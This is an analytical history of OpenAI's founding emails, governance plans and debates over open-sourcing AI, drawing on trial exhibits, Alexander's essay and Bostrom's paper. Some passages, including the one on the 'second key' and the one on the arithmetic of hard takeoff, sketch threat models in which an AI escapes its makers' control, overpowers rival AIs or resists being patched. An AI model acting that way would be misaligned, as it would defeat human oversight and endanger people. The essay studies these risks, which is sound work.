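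On 20 November Altman described a different arrangement in an email that became Exhibit 25. The lab, then called YC AI, would have a board of Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange because of Musk's reply, in which he questioned the non-profit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. He also wanted the lab to be independent of YC, but did not comment on the safety rule.

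The November version was weaker than the October one. October's separate Safety Board could have blocked a release that the lab's managers wanted. The November rule only required researchers to ask the directors, who were the managers' superiors and would have had the final say anyway.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have adopted either version. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), sent to California's registry of charities, includes its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and its bylaws, effective from 4 January 2016. The certificate commits the organisation to fund AI research and to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" leave room to withhold something, but the certificate doesn't mention safety or include OpenAI's familiar promise to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

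The eleven pages of bylaws contain no rule on dangerous technology and don't provide for a Safety Board. They give the directors general control of the organisation, so the directors could have forbidden any release they knew about. The directors could also have set up a safety committee by an ordinary resolution, and the employment contracts may have included the rule Altman described, but neither the resolutions nor the contracts are public. On a later version of its website, OpenAI wrote that "in the long term" it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private, which suggests that it didn't have any yet.

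Even if the rule had gone into the bylaws, a majority of the directors could have removed it, because only OpenAI's members could amend the bylaws and the directors were its members. The rule would also have applied only to release. In a hard takeoff, the system may escape people's control, or its owners may start using it to gain power, while it is still running inside the lab, and a board vote on publication can't prevent either.

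Ten years later, OpenAI's non-profit did get a power much like the second key. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing in October 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, the non-profit can now halt the release of a model. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. Unlike the directors in 2016, they can't quietly drop these terms, because the company made the agreement with a public authority.

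### Freemind

Musk stated his fear of DeepMind most plainly in another email to Altman that November (Exhibit 12 at the trial). He now wanted the lab to be a pure non-profit focused on "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity". (Strong AI is an older term for roughly what people now call AGI.) He suggested the name Freemind, to convey that anyone could use what the lab built, and called this "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

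The ring comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where it gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even owners who mean well. Musk had some grounds for the comparison, because Hassabis did at times favour a single dominant project. But Hassabis thought one careful leader would protect against reckless rivals, while Musk thought the leader itself was the threat. Tolkien's heroes destroy the ring rather than share it. Altman had ruled out the equivalent for AI in May, when he decided that nobody could stop its development.

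Digital Today reports that Altman at first thought the name Freemind was too close to DeepMind and suggested Axon, after the nerve fibre that carries a cell's signals. He soon changed his mind and said Freemind "definitely conveys the right spirit", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. They also considered naming the lab after the computer scientist Alan Turing, but Musk wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test because it sounded too much like replacing humans.

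In the same exchange Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he should act on it. He offered the lab data from Tesla's cars and as much of his time as was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He had apparently hoped to stay in the background, but decided to "bite the bullet" and admit that he was closely involved. He made these offers in private and they would have required some sacrifice, so they are good evidence that he meant what he had been telling audiences since 2014. They are weaker evidence of what exactly he feared. He didn't explain how the claim about timelines ("near-term") was connected to the claim about control (the ring).

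At the trial in 2026, Musk gave a more personal reason. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's beginnings to a quarrel in which the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. Neither Musk nor Altman mentions the quarrel in the published emails of 2015, but they may well have talked about it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that a famous dinner with Musk at the Rosewood hotel was only one of many they had around that time. The emails do confirm that both men wanted a counterweight to Google.

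### What they told the public

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening on 8 December. Musk wanted to ensure "that the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote of AI not being "concentrated in the hands of the few". The announcement published three days later, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the same day, used neither phrase. It turned the founders' fear about somebody else into a goal of their own, saying that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

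The word "safely" has since disappeared from the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence with the word on 12 December, but the copy now on the website of OpenAI (2015) reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI probably made the change early, since the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording in an essay dated 17 December. It may only have been fixing a clumsy phrase. But "safely" was the announcement's only limit on distribution, and without it OpenAI promises more than the founders had agreed on in private.

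The announcement also leaves out the ongoing conversation about what to open-source that Altman had expected in June, and the rule for dangerous technology he had planned in November. It says that the lab will strongly encourage researchers to publish and will share any patents with the world. OpenAI went further when it applied for tax exemption in 2016, telling the US tax authority that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Musk had privately called the threat near-term, but the announcement says it's hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. It doesn't mention Google, DeepMind or takeoff.

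Some of this was tact. Brockman told Musk on 22 November that the message mostly had to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire, many of whom worked for the companies the founders feared. Musk also wanted the public to root for them. He thought the planned $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. The announcement used the $1 billion figure but said OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk contributed about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to trial documents reported by Big Technology.

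*Should AI Be Open?* quotes an interview with the journalist Steven Levy in which the founders were more open about control. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number. "We think probably many is good," he said, adding that it would also be good if each AI could be an extension of an individual's will. In the same interview, Altman expressed hope that many AIs would keep the occasional bad one in check.

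### The founding argument

The founders never wrote their argument out in full, but its parts are all in these papers:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AGI.
2. It is dangerous for one company or person to control it.
3. If many people have AIs of about the same strength, those AIs keep one another in check.

They concluded that the safest course was to build AGI before a would-be monopolist did and then spread it widely.

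The first premise, that nobody can prevent AGI, is plausible but supports less than Altman concluded from it. AGI might still be delayed, and ten more years of safety research could make a large difference. Altman himself had proposed rules in March that would have slowed a takeoff. Even if someone will build AGI, the case for a new lab also depends on that lab being more careful than Google and finishing first or close behind, because a careful lab that finished a distant third would have no AGI to distribute when it mattered.

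The second premise is the strongest of the three, and it applies to any owner, including a foundation with five governors.

Brockman gave the clearest version of the third premise the following March, when a fact checker at Wired asked him about OpenAI's thinking. He wrote that the plan was appealing because "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk approved the wording. The argument depends on the agents having about equal capabilities, a condition the announcement leaves out.

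Suppose ten AIs are equally strong, one turns hostile, and the other nine combine against it. To overpower them, the hostile AI must become more than nine times as strong as each of the others, which takes a lead of a little over three doublings. If AI doubles in ability once a year, that is a lead of more than three years, and the others have plenty of time to respond. If it doubles every week, a lead of just over three weeks is enough. A hard takeoff therefore removes the rough equality that the third premise depends on, even if ten groups start almost level.

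Giving everyone the same program wouldn't make them equally powerful, because a company with a thousand times as many computers could run a thousand times as many copies. Even equal power wouldn't protect people if attacking were much easier than defending, as in Alexander's comparison with sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb.

The founders' two safeguards also conflict. If the board spends a month checking a system before releasing it, everyone else gets a version that is a month old. If capability doubles every year, the lab's current system is about 6% better than the one it releases. If capability doubles every week, the current system is about 20 times better, and the month of checking has created the concentrated power that OpenAI was meant to prevent. Releasing the system immediately would keep things more equal, but nobody would have checked it. Even calling a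 board meeting could take too long, since the bylaws required 48 hours' notice of a special meeting unless the directors waived it.

The argument works much better in a slow takeoff. Several companies had models of similar strength for much of the 2020s, so the founders weren't foolish to expect many AIs. But by the end of 2015 Altman was helping to found a lab whose main protection against tyranny would fail in a sudden takeoff like the one he had warned of that February.

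### One more runner

OpenAI's founders feared an AI race that Google would win, so they entered it themselves, which left every lab less time to be careful.

Brockman came closest to answering this objection in his email of 22 November. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", collaborate widely, and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. Its non-profit status was meant to help, since it would have no shareholders pressing it to release a product early. Altman's answer was his opening argument from May, that the race would happen with or without them. Facebook had a large AI lab by then, so DeepMind already had a competitor.

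This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on rivals believing it. Brockman added in brackets that neutrality was probably the best way to become a leading research institution, so it was partly a means of competing. The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* suggest that it failed to ease the rivalry even on the first day. On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day to try to kill it, and that its people had been "literally cornering" researchers at a conference. He wanted to raise each person's pay by between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's pay by $100,000, from $175,000 to $275,000. DeepMind's account isn't in the court papers, but either way the two labs were bidding for the same few people.

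That afternoon Musk congratulated the new staff. He told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side, and that OpenAI would prevail if they hired the best people. People talk this way about a contest, and the founders did not promise in 2015 to stand aside if a careful rival got close to AGI first, as a neutral group might have.

Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can also use their reasoning, so each new lab can give the next founder a reason to start another. Musk used it again in 2023 for his company xAI, when OpenAI was among the leaders. Fortune (2023) reports him saying that AGI was going to happen, so the choice was to "be a spectator or a participant", and that nobody should want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

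## The January 2016 emails on open-sourcing AI

On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, arguing that giving AI research away could be disastrous in a hard takeoff. Hassabis sent the essay to Musk on 2 January. Within an hour, Musk and Sutskever had agreed in private that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Of the published emails, Sutskever's is the earliest in which an OpenAI founder uses the term "hard takeoff".

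### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander began with a parable in which some people in the 1920s fear that one country will get a monopoly on the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. A bomb with even a slight fault goes off on the workbench and destroys half the planet. Within a week, careless builders who meant no harm have destroyed both halves.

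He then described AI development as a race between two imaginary researchers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about safety and only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them, run them on a supercomputer and skip the tests, so the most careless person sets the pace for everyone.

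Publishing is this dangerous only if the takeoff is hard and a safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one. Alexander argued that both conditions hold.

In his example of a hard takeoff, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. He thought this was possible because evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. Perhaps the basic design of intelligence is hard to find but easy to scale up. Researchers who could build a cow-level AI might then reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many again.

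The comparison with evolution is weak evidence for a fast takeoff. Much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge, with little change in their brains. Adding another zero to the number of neurons also takes at least ten times the computing power. As in Legg's Halloween scenario, this kind of takeoff is sudden only if the extra hardware has already been bought and installed.

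Alexander argued more convincingly that safety takes extra time. He pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff, after years of work by excellent engineers and use by tens of millions of people. Google patches such errors, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Tests on a cow-level AI might also fail to predict how it would behave once it was superhuman. Dr. Good would therefore have a lot of work to do at the cow level, and he could finish it only if nobody else ran the program in the meantime.

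He granted that OpenAI's plan for many roughly equal AIs made sense if AI improved slowly and people could control it easily. If the takeoff was fast but AI stayed obedient, the danger would be a malicious user, and he thought publishing the research would help such a person. He said little about a slow takeoff with machines that are hard to control. In that case, careless people could do a lot of damage with published designs, but outsiders would have time to study those designs and find their faults.

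Alexander was much less worried than OpenAI's founders about AI having a single owner. People had once feared that Microsoft would use its monopoly to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He also thought a government would step in if anyone gained even a quarter of its power. It could not do so if AI advanced too quickly for it to respond, but that would be a hard takeoff, in which publishing is dangerous. If Google did end up ruling the world, he thought that would be far better than extinction.

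Much of the disagreement depends on this ranking. People who consider a permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction, or who expect AI to be fairly easy to control, have more reason to favour openness. Alexander's reliance on governments also assumes that the government doesn't own the AI.

He ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman's "second key" would have been such a process, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have adopted it.

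### An hour of emails

Just after SpaceX landed one of its rockets, Hassabis wrote to Musk under the subject line "congrats on the falcon 9". He brought up the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been praising open-source AI. He presumed Musk realised that this was no "panacea" for safety, and warned that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He wrote that Alexander's essay covered some of the more obvious arguments, but that there were other important considerations, which he didn't name. He asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

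Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes later, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summed up the essay as warning that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind.

He didn't dispute this, and wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

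When OpenAI published the emails in 2024, it redacted the name of the person who had sent Musk the essay. An unredacted copy became public in the 2026 trial as Exhibit 516, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it with Hassabis's name. Hassabis had a stake in OpenAI's policy. Openness helped OpenAI hire researchers he was competing for, but it also let DeepMind use anything OpenAI published. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, made that second point to Musk two years later, warning that open research might be helping Google "for free", according to The Verge. Hassabis was arguing against a policy that partly benefited his own company, which is some reason to think he meant what he wrote.

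The published emails contain no reply to him. He may not have known that two of OpenAI's founders had just accepted much of his argument.

Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, or what would count as getting closer to AGI. The second omission is more serious, because a lab that plans to become less open gradually needs to notice when AGI is near. It can do that in a slow takeoff, but in a hard takeoff it might have only a few weeks' warning. By then the crucial ideas could have been in print for years, and the lab couldn't take back what its rivals had already read. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer in 2017, long before anybody knew how much other labs would build on it. Sutskever's policy therefore suits a slow takeoff better than the hard takeoff he used to justify it.

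### How publishing can lose the race

Suppose a careful lab is 12 months ahead of a careless one. Once the careful lab's system works, the lab needs another six months to make it safe, a step the careless lab skips. If the careful lab's system first works in month 0, that lab finishes in month 6 and the careless one in month 12.

Now suppose the careful lab publishes its research as it goes, which cuts its lead to one month. The careless lab finishes in month 1, five months before the careful one. The rule is simple:

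margin = lead − time spent on safety

The careful lab finishes first only if its lead is longer than the time its safety work takes. With a 12-month lead and six months of safety work, it would have finished six months ahead. Publishing cut the lead to one month, so it would now finish five months behind.

If AI doubles in ability every week after that point, it doubles 21 times in five months. The careless lab's system is then about two million times as capable as it was at first, and the careful lab is only just ready to switch on a safe one. The safe AI is far too weak to restrain the other, and a method for making AI safe is of little use once people have lost control of the dangerous one.

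If AI capability doubles once a year, the careless lab's system becomes only about a third more capable in those five months. People can probably still switch it off, regulators can order the company to fix it, and the company can copy the careful lab's safety method once that method is ready. The careful lab loses some business. Five months might still matter if the first version could already help someone make a deadly virus, because that harm wouldn't depend on how fast the system improves.

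By the same arithmetic, DeepMind has a reason to care what OpenAI publishes. Suppose DeepMind is the careful leader, with OpenAI four months behind it and a careless lab 12 months behind it. If OpenAI publishes everything, the careless lab catches up to within a month of OpenAI, which puts it five months behind DeepMind. The careless lab then finishes a month before DeepMind completes its safety work, even though DeepMind has published nothing.

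However, secrecy may not preserve a 12-month lead, because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. If the careless lab caught up to within four months even without the publications, it would still finish two months before the careful lab, which would have given up the benefits of openness for nothing.

### Bostrom's analysis

The six months of safety work come from Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the fullest analysis of the question from these years. He released a first version in 2016 and published the paper in a journal in 2017, thanking Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, among others, for comments. He considered the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get its owners to use it for the common good.

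On the control problem, Bostrom worried mainly that openness would take away a leading lab's chance to pause. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A lab in a close race also can't adopt safety measures that make its AI worse without losing its lead. His example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If ability doubles every week and falls in proportion to speed, a lead of about seven weeks makes up for the handicap. If ability doubles once a year, the lab needs a lead of nearly seven years. In this respect a slow takeoff is harder for a careful lab, although being behind in one is also less dangerous.

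Bostrom doubted the hope of OpenAI's founders that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs that different groups build from the same published code may share a flaw and fail together. Competition among AIs also doesn't guarantee that people will benefit. He pointed out that prehistoric humans were many and competed with one another, but this did little to help the other hominid species of the time.

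He agreed with Musk that openness should make it less likely for one developer to monopolise AI. But he also described a case in which it would do the reverse. Suppose that AGI needs *k* more ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of *r* a year. A group of *n* people working for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *q* and all of them with probability *q*ᵏ, where

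q = 1 − e^(−rny)

With *r* = 0.1 and five ideas missing, a researcher working alone for a year has about a 1 in 128,000 chance of finding them all, while a team of ten has a 10% chance. If other labs publish four of the five, the lone researcher's chance rises to nearly 10% and the team's to 63%. The team is still ahead, but its chance is now about 7 times the lone researcher's, down from about 13,000 times.

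Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic. But it shows how openness could help a small group take control of the future if powerful enough computers already exist and one last idea sets off an intelligence explosion. If the scarce resource is computing power instead, sharing ideas shifts the advantage to whoever owns the most computers, mostly rich companies and governments. The large AI models of the 2020s have been closer to this second case.

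### The best case for openness

Bostrom considered openness fairly. His best argument for it is that it lets outsiders help with safety research. Developers can fool themselves about whether their AI is safe more easily than about whether it works, because they can see when it doesn't work. Outsiders can correct this bias, but only if they can see what the developers are doing. They may also be more willing than a lab's own staff to work on safety, which benefits everyone but earns the lab little.

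Another argument for openness is that it can reduce the pressure to race. If every lab expects to share in the benefits of AI whoever finishes first, each has less reason to cut corners. And if AGI is a long way off, publishing today may do no harm later, because the ideas would have spread by then anyway. Publishing also gives people better medicine, safer cars and cheaper software sooner.

These arguments are good if takeoff is slow, because outsiders would have time to find problems and labs would have time to fix them. Some of them don't require a lab to publish its code. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good so long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally favoured openness about a lab's goals and governance.

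The AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) proposed a similar compromise in *Clopen AI*. She thought labs could share papers and data fairly safely, since it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them, but that releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe. Anyone with enough computers could run it, and it might copy itself across the internet. She suggested publishing the code that defines the AI's objective, so that the public could check it, and withholding the code that pursues that objective. This would work less well for language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers they learn in training as well as on the objective their makers write down. She also suggested that the leading companies agree on common guidelines for what to share, which doesn't require separating the objective from the rest of the code.

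Bostrom also considered a lab that starts open and closes later, as Sutskever had proposed in private. He thought such a lab might get the early benefits of openness without the later costs, but would lose one of the main reasons for being open, because a policy that the lab can reverse is not "a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Rivals who know that the lab will close near the end have no more reason to slow down than if it had been closed from the start. Sutskever's answer was that OpenAI would share the benefits but not the science. That position is coherent, but outsiders would have to trust OpenAI, since they can't inspect a promise about future benefits as they can a released program.

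### What OpenAI told outsiders

In December 2015, Altman told an interviewer that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. But in an email three weeks later, Sutskever said he expected the sharing to stop at some point, and he gave recruitment as the reason for sharing until then.

Hiring was a real consideration. Bostrom observed that good researchers, especially young ones, like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that wants to hire them has a reason to be open apart from altruism. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that they couldn't yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought large computer clusters mattered less.

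If ideas are what everyone lacks, though, a lab that publishes them gives its rivals what they need most. The belief that ideas are scarce therefore makes openness more useful for hiring but also more dangerous when AI is close to being built. It also fits awkwardly with his January warning about someone with an overwhelming amount of hardware, since that person would be a threat mainly because OpenAI had supplied the ideas.

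OpenAI came closer to explaining its plan to the public in March, when a fact checker at Wired asked whether it was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer he sent to Musk, Brockman wrote that giving it away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also wrote that OpenAI would give away the benefits of its research in all cases. Musk answered, "Sounds good".

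Brockman's draft contains most of what Sutskever had written in January, including the distinction between the research and its benefits, but in milder terms. Brockman wrote that becoming less open might make sense, where Sutskever had been sure it would. He also wrote only of not sharing the science immediately, which could mean a delay of a few months, whereas Sutskever thought OpenAI need not share it at all. Brockman left out recruitment and the hard takeoff. His readers would have learned that OpenAI might one day withhold something, but not that its research director already expected it to.

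In May, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they were afraid OpenAI would persuade the public that all closed-source AI was wrong. According to The Verge's summary of the email, Exhibit 532 at the trial, Brockman planned to reassure them. "We don't have a problem with people keeping things proprietary," he wrote, adding that it was fine to make money from AI and that OpenAI might have revenue of its own one day. Musk replied by asking who had called from Google.

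This goes further than the January emails because Brockman accepted secrecy for ordinary business reasons. But he was mostly talking about other companies and had a practical motive for keeping Google calm. He didn't say that OpenAI would keep its own research secret to earn the revenue.

The emails didn't change what OpenAI published in 2016. Its tax return for the year lists nearly half a dozen research papers and a test version of OpenAI Gym, a free toolkit for training AI systems. Publishing this work was the short-term part of Sutskever's plan. OpenAI announced the long-term part in its 2018 Charter, which said it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

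### What "Open" meant

OpenAI published the January emails on 5 March 2024, a few days after Musk first sued. In a blog post signed by Sutskever, Altman, Brockman and two other founders, OpenAI (2024) argued that Musk had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and cited his "Yup" as proof. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) drew the same conclusion in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*. In the main text of its blog post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email without the earlier sentences on hard takeoff or the later remark about recruitment, but it reproduced the whole email in a note.

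OpenAI was right that Musk had agreed to it becoming somewhat less open. His one-word reply, sent within five minutes, is weak evidence alone, but he also approved Brockman's answer for Wired in March. When a newspaper asked him about AI in April 2016, he said OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AI's power was widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", but didn't mention publishing research.

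The emails don't show that Musk agreed to secrecy for the sake of profit. In the 2024 complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*, his lawyers claimed that the founders had agreed to an open-source lab, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", that would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons. On that account, Musk could say "Yup" to Sutskever in 2016 and still object in October 2020, after OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3. He told Altman then that being hypocritical, or at least appearing so, wasn't a winning approach, and that OpenAI should "at least change the name".

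Musk had difficulty proving that anyone had made the promise. Fortune (2024) reported in October that he had not produced a signed founding agreement and was relying on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which includes the loose qualifier "when applicable". He also hadn't objected in May 2016 when Brockman told him that proprietary AI was fine. His own company, xAI, weakened his position further. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a report on the trial, quotes him answering "No, but it will" when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced Grok models.

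Critics of closed AI suspect that safety is an excuse for secrecy. During the public row over Musk's first lawsuit, Yann LeCun complained that some people were lobbying governments to restrict open-source AI by invoking "the fantasy of existential risk" (Fortune, March 2024). LeCun wasn't writing about the 2016 emails, but they count against the simplest form of his suspicion. When Sutskever wrote to Musk, OpenAI was three weeks old and had nothing to sell, and he was responding to an argument from a blogger with no AI lab. OpenAI therefore can't have invented the argument later to excuse a commercial decision.

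But a sincere argument for keeping AI methods secret can become convenient for the group that makes it. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful about safety, whether or not they are. By 2026, a company in OpenAI's position also had strong commercial reasons to keep its methods from rivals. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI used its closing argument at the trial to defend removing the open-source wording from its certificate, saying that staying closed would avoid speeding up its competitors' progress.

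That reason fits both explanations. A lab can keep its research from careless rivals to gain time to make its own system safe, or from competitors to stop them from selling the same product. The explanations differ in what the lab does with its lead. In the example above, secrecy helps only because the careful lab spends six of its 12 months on safety. If it releases its system as soon as the system works, it gains a year of sales but makes the world no safer. OpenAI had no such lead in January 2016, so Sutskever and Musk could agree to be less open without deciding how they would use the time.

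## Sutskever's 2017 forecast that AGI could arrive overnight

When Musk and Sutskever agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, neither said when that might happen. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, labs could run such large experiments overnight that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He was forecasting that AGI could arrive suddenly, which might or might not lead to a fast takeoff. He made the forecast after changing his mind about what was holding back AI research.

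### From ideas to computers

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" increased every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two to three years, but would probably pass 10%, given DeepMind's resources. In the same email he wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so his figure may include a safety margin. DeepMind had not created a deep mind three years later, which is consistent with a forecast of little more than 10%.

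Musk was also surprised that researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", which didn't sound very hard to him. He suggested linking a large number of neural networks. Sutskever replied that morning that concepts were only one of several problems. He said AI also had to learn from unlabelled data, apply what it learned in one task to another, and keep learning throughout its life, and that it was still doing badly with language. In the same email, he ranked ideas above big clusters of computers. He added that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell".

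In a June 2017 update to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever explained that a large cluster used to let a lab run many experiments at once but couldn't speed up a single big one, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive.

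### "The business of building AGI"

Sutskever set out the full argument on 12 July 2017, in an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI". He wrote that people call a problem hard when clever people have failed to solve it for a long time. He thought this had misled people about AI, because neural networks, one of the field's earliest and simplest ideas, had been right all along but had needed modern hardware to work.

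Sutskever also wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. His explanation was that researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads during longer runs, and if a run is shorter, they just use a bigger model. He concluded that hardware limits what researchers can discover, because it determines how large a model they can train in about a week. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

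The evidence for the 7-to-10-day rule is mixed. The appendix to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's 2018 study of computing power, lists training times for nine well-known models. They range from 4 to 30 days, and only two fall between 7 and 10. The transformer is a bigger problem for Sutskever's argument. Google's researchers had published it a month before he wrote, and by OpenAI's estimate they trained it with about as much compute as he and his colleagues had used for a translation model in 2014. The hardware needed to discover the transformer had therefore existed for about three years, but people had lacked the idea. Hardware mattered more afterwards, when labs trained far larger versions.

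Sutskever then forecast that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. The traditional pace, known as Moore's law, is a doubling about every two years. Over four years, the two rates give:

10⁴ = 10,000 times faster

2^(4/2) = 4 times faster

A ten-hour overnight run is about a twentieth as long as a run of 7 to 10 days. If hardware were 10,000 times faster in 2021 than in 2017, one night would do roughly 500 times as much work as a full-length run in 2017. If hardware improved at the traditional pace, one night would do about a fifth as much work as that 2017 run.

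The forecast also depended on finding the right algorithm. Sutskever thought several key ideas were missing, such as how to make a system curious, or how to teach it to count, then multiply, then solve word problems. He expected researchers to find the algorithm within another two to four years by using the new hardware to experiment in simulations where AI agents compete. He therefore expected AGI around 2023 to 2025, though he thought a lucky lab might get there in 2021.

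Suppose a lab tries one new idea every night and expects success to take three years on average. Its chance of success on any given night is about 1 in 1,100, and its chance over the first year is about 28%. Since nobody could know which night would bring success, the lab would need its safety measures in place before the first attempt.

### A jump without self-improvement

In Sutskever's scenario, people who already have enough computing power keep trying programs until they find one that works, whereas in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, machines improve machines. Sutskever's scenario also reverses the order of events in Legg's Halloween scenario, in which researchers had the program first and then moved it to a bigger computer.

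The size of the jump depends on how much spare hardware has built up by the time the right algorithm is found. Suppose the algorithm needs one night on the computers of 2021. Sutskever thought hardware might get ten times faster again in the fifth year, while the search for the algorithm continued. Whoever found it after that could train a system with ten times the necessary compute in one night, or about 200 times as much in 7 to 10 days. Within two weeks of the first success, the result might be far beyond human ability, without the machine changing any of its own code. But it might be only slightly better if extra compute brings the strongly diminishing returns that Legg had thought possible in 2011.

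The forecast's weak point is its assumption that AGI depends on a single algorithm. If a partly right algorithm produces a partly capable machine, people will see mediocre AGI before excellent AGI, as Christiano argued. Algorithms have improved fairly gradually on average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that each year's improvements are worth about a threefold increase in compute, with a plausible range of two to six. At the central rate, it takes about four years to gain a factor of 100. But that average may include occasional leaps, and a single discovery worth a factor of 100 would help every lab with the hardware to use it.

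Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, thought hardware mattered even more. In a January 2018 email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient", and noted that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. If he was right, no algorithm is missing, and AI should improve about as steadily as companies add computers. The overnight jump Sutskever forecast would therefore require someone to find a missing idea when hardware was already plentiful.

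In the published part of his email, Sutskever wrote that with enough funding OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That part doesn't cover whether AGI would then improve itself, how quickly it might do so, or what OpenAI would do with it immediately after it arrived.

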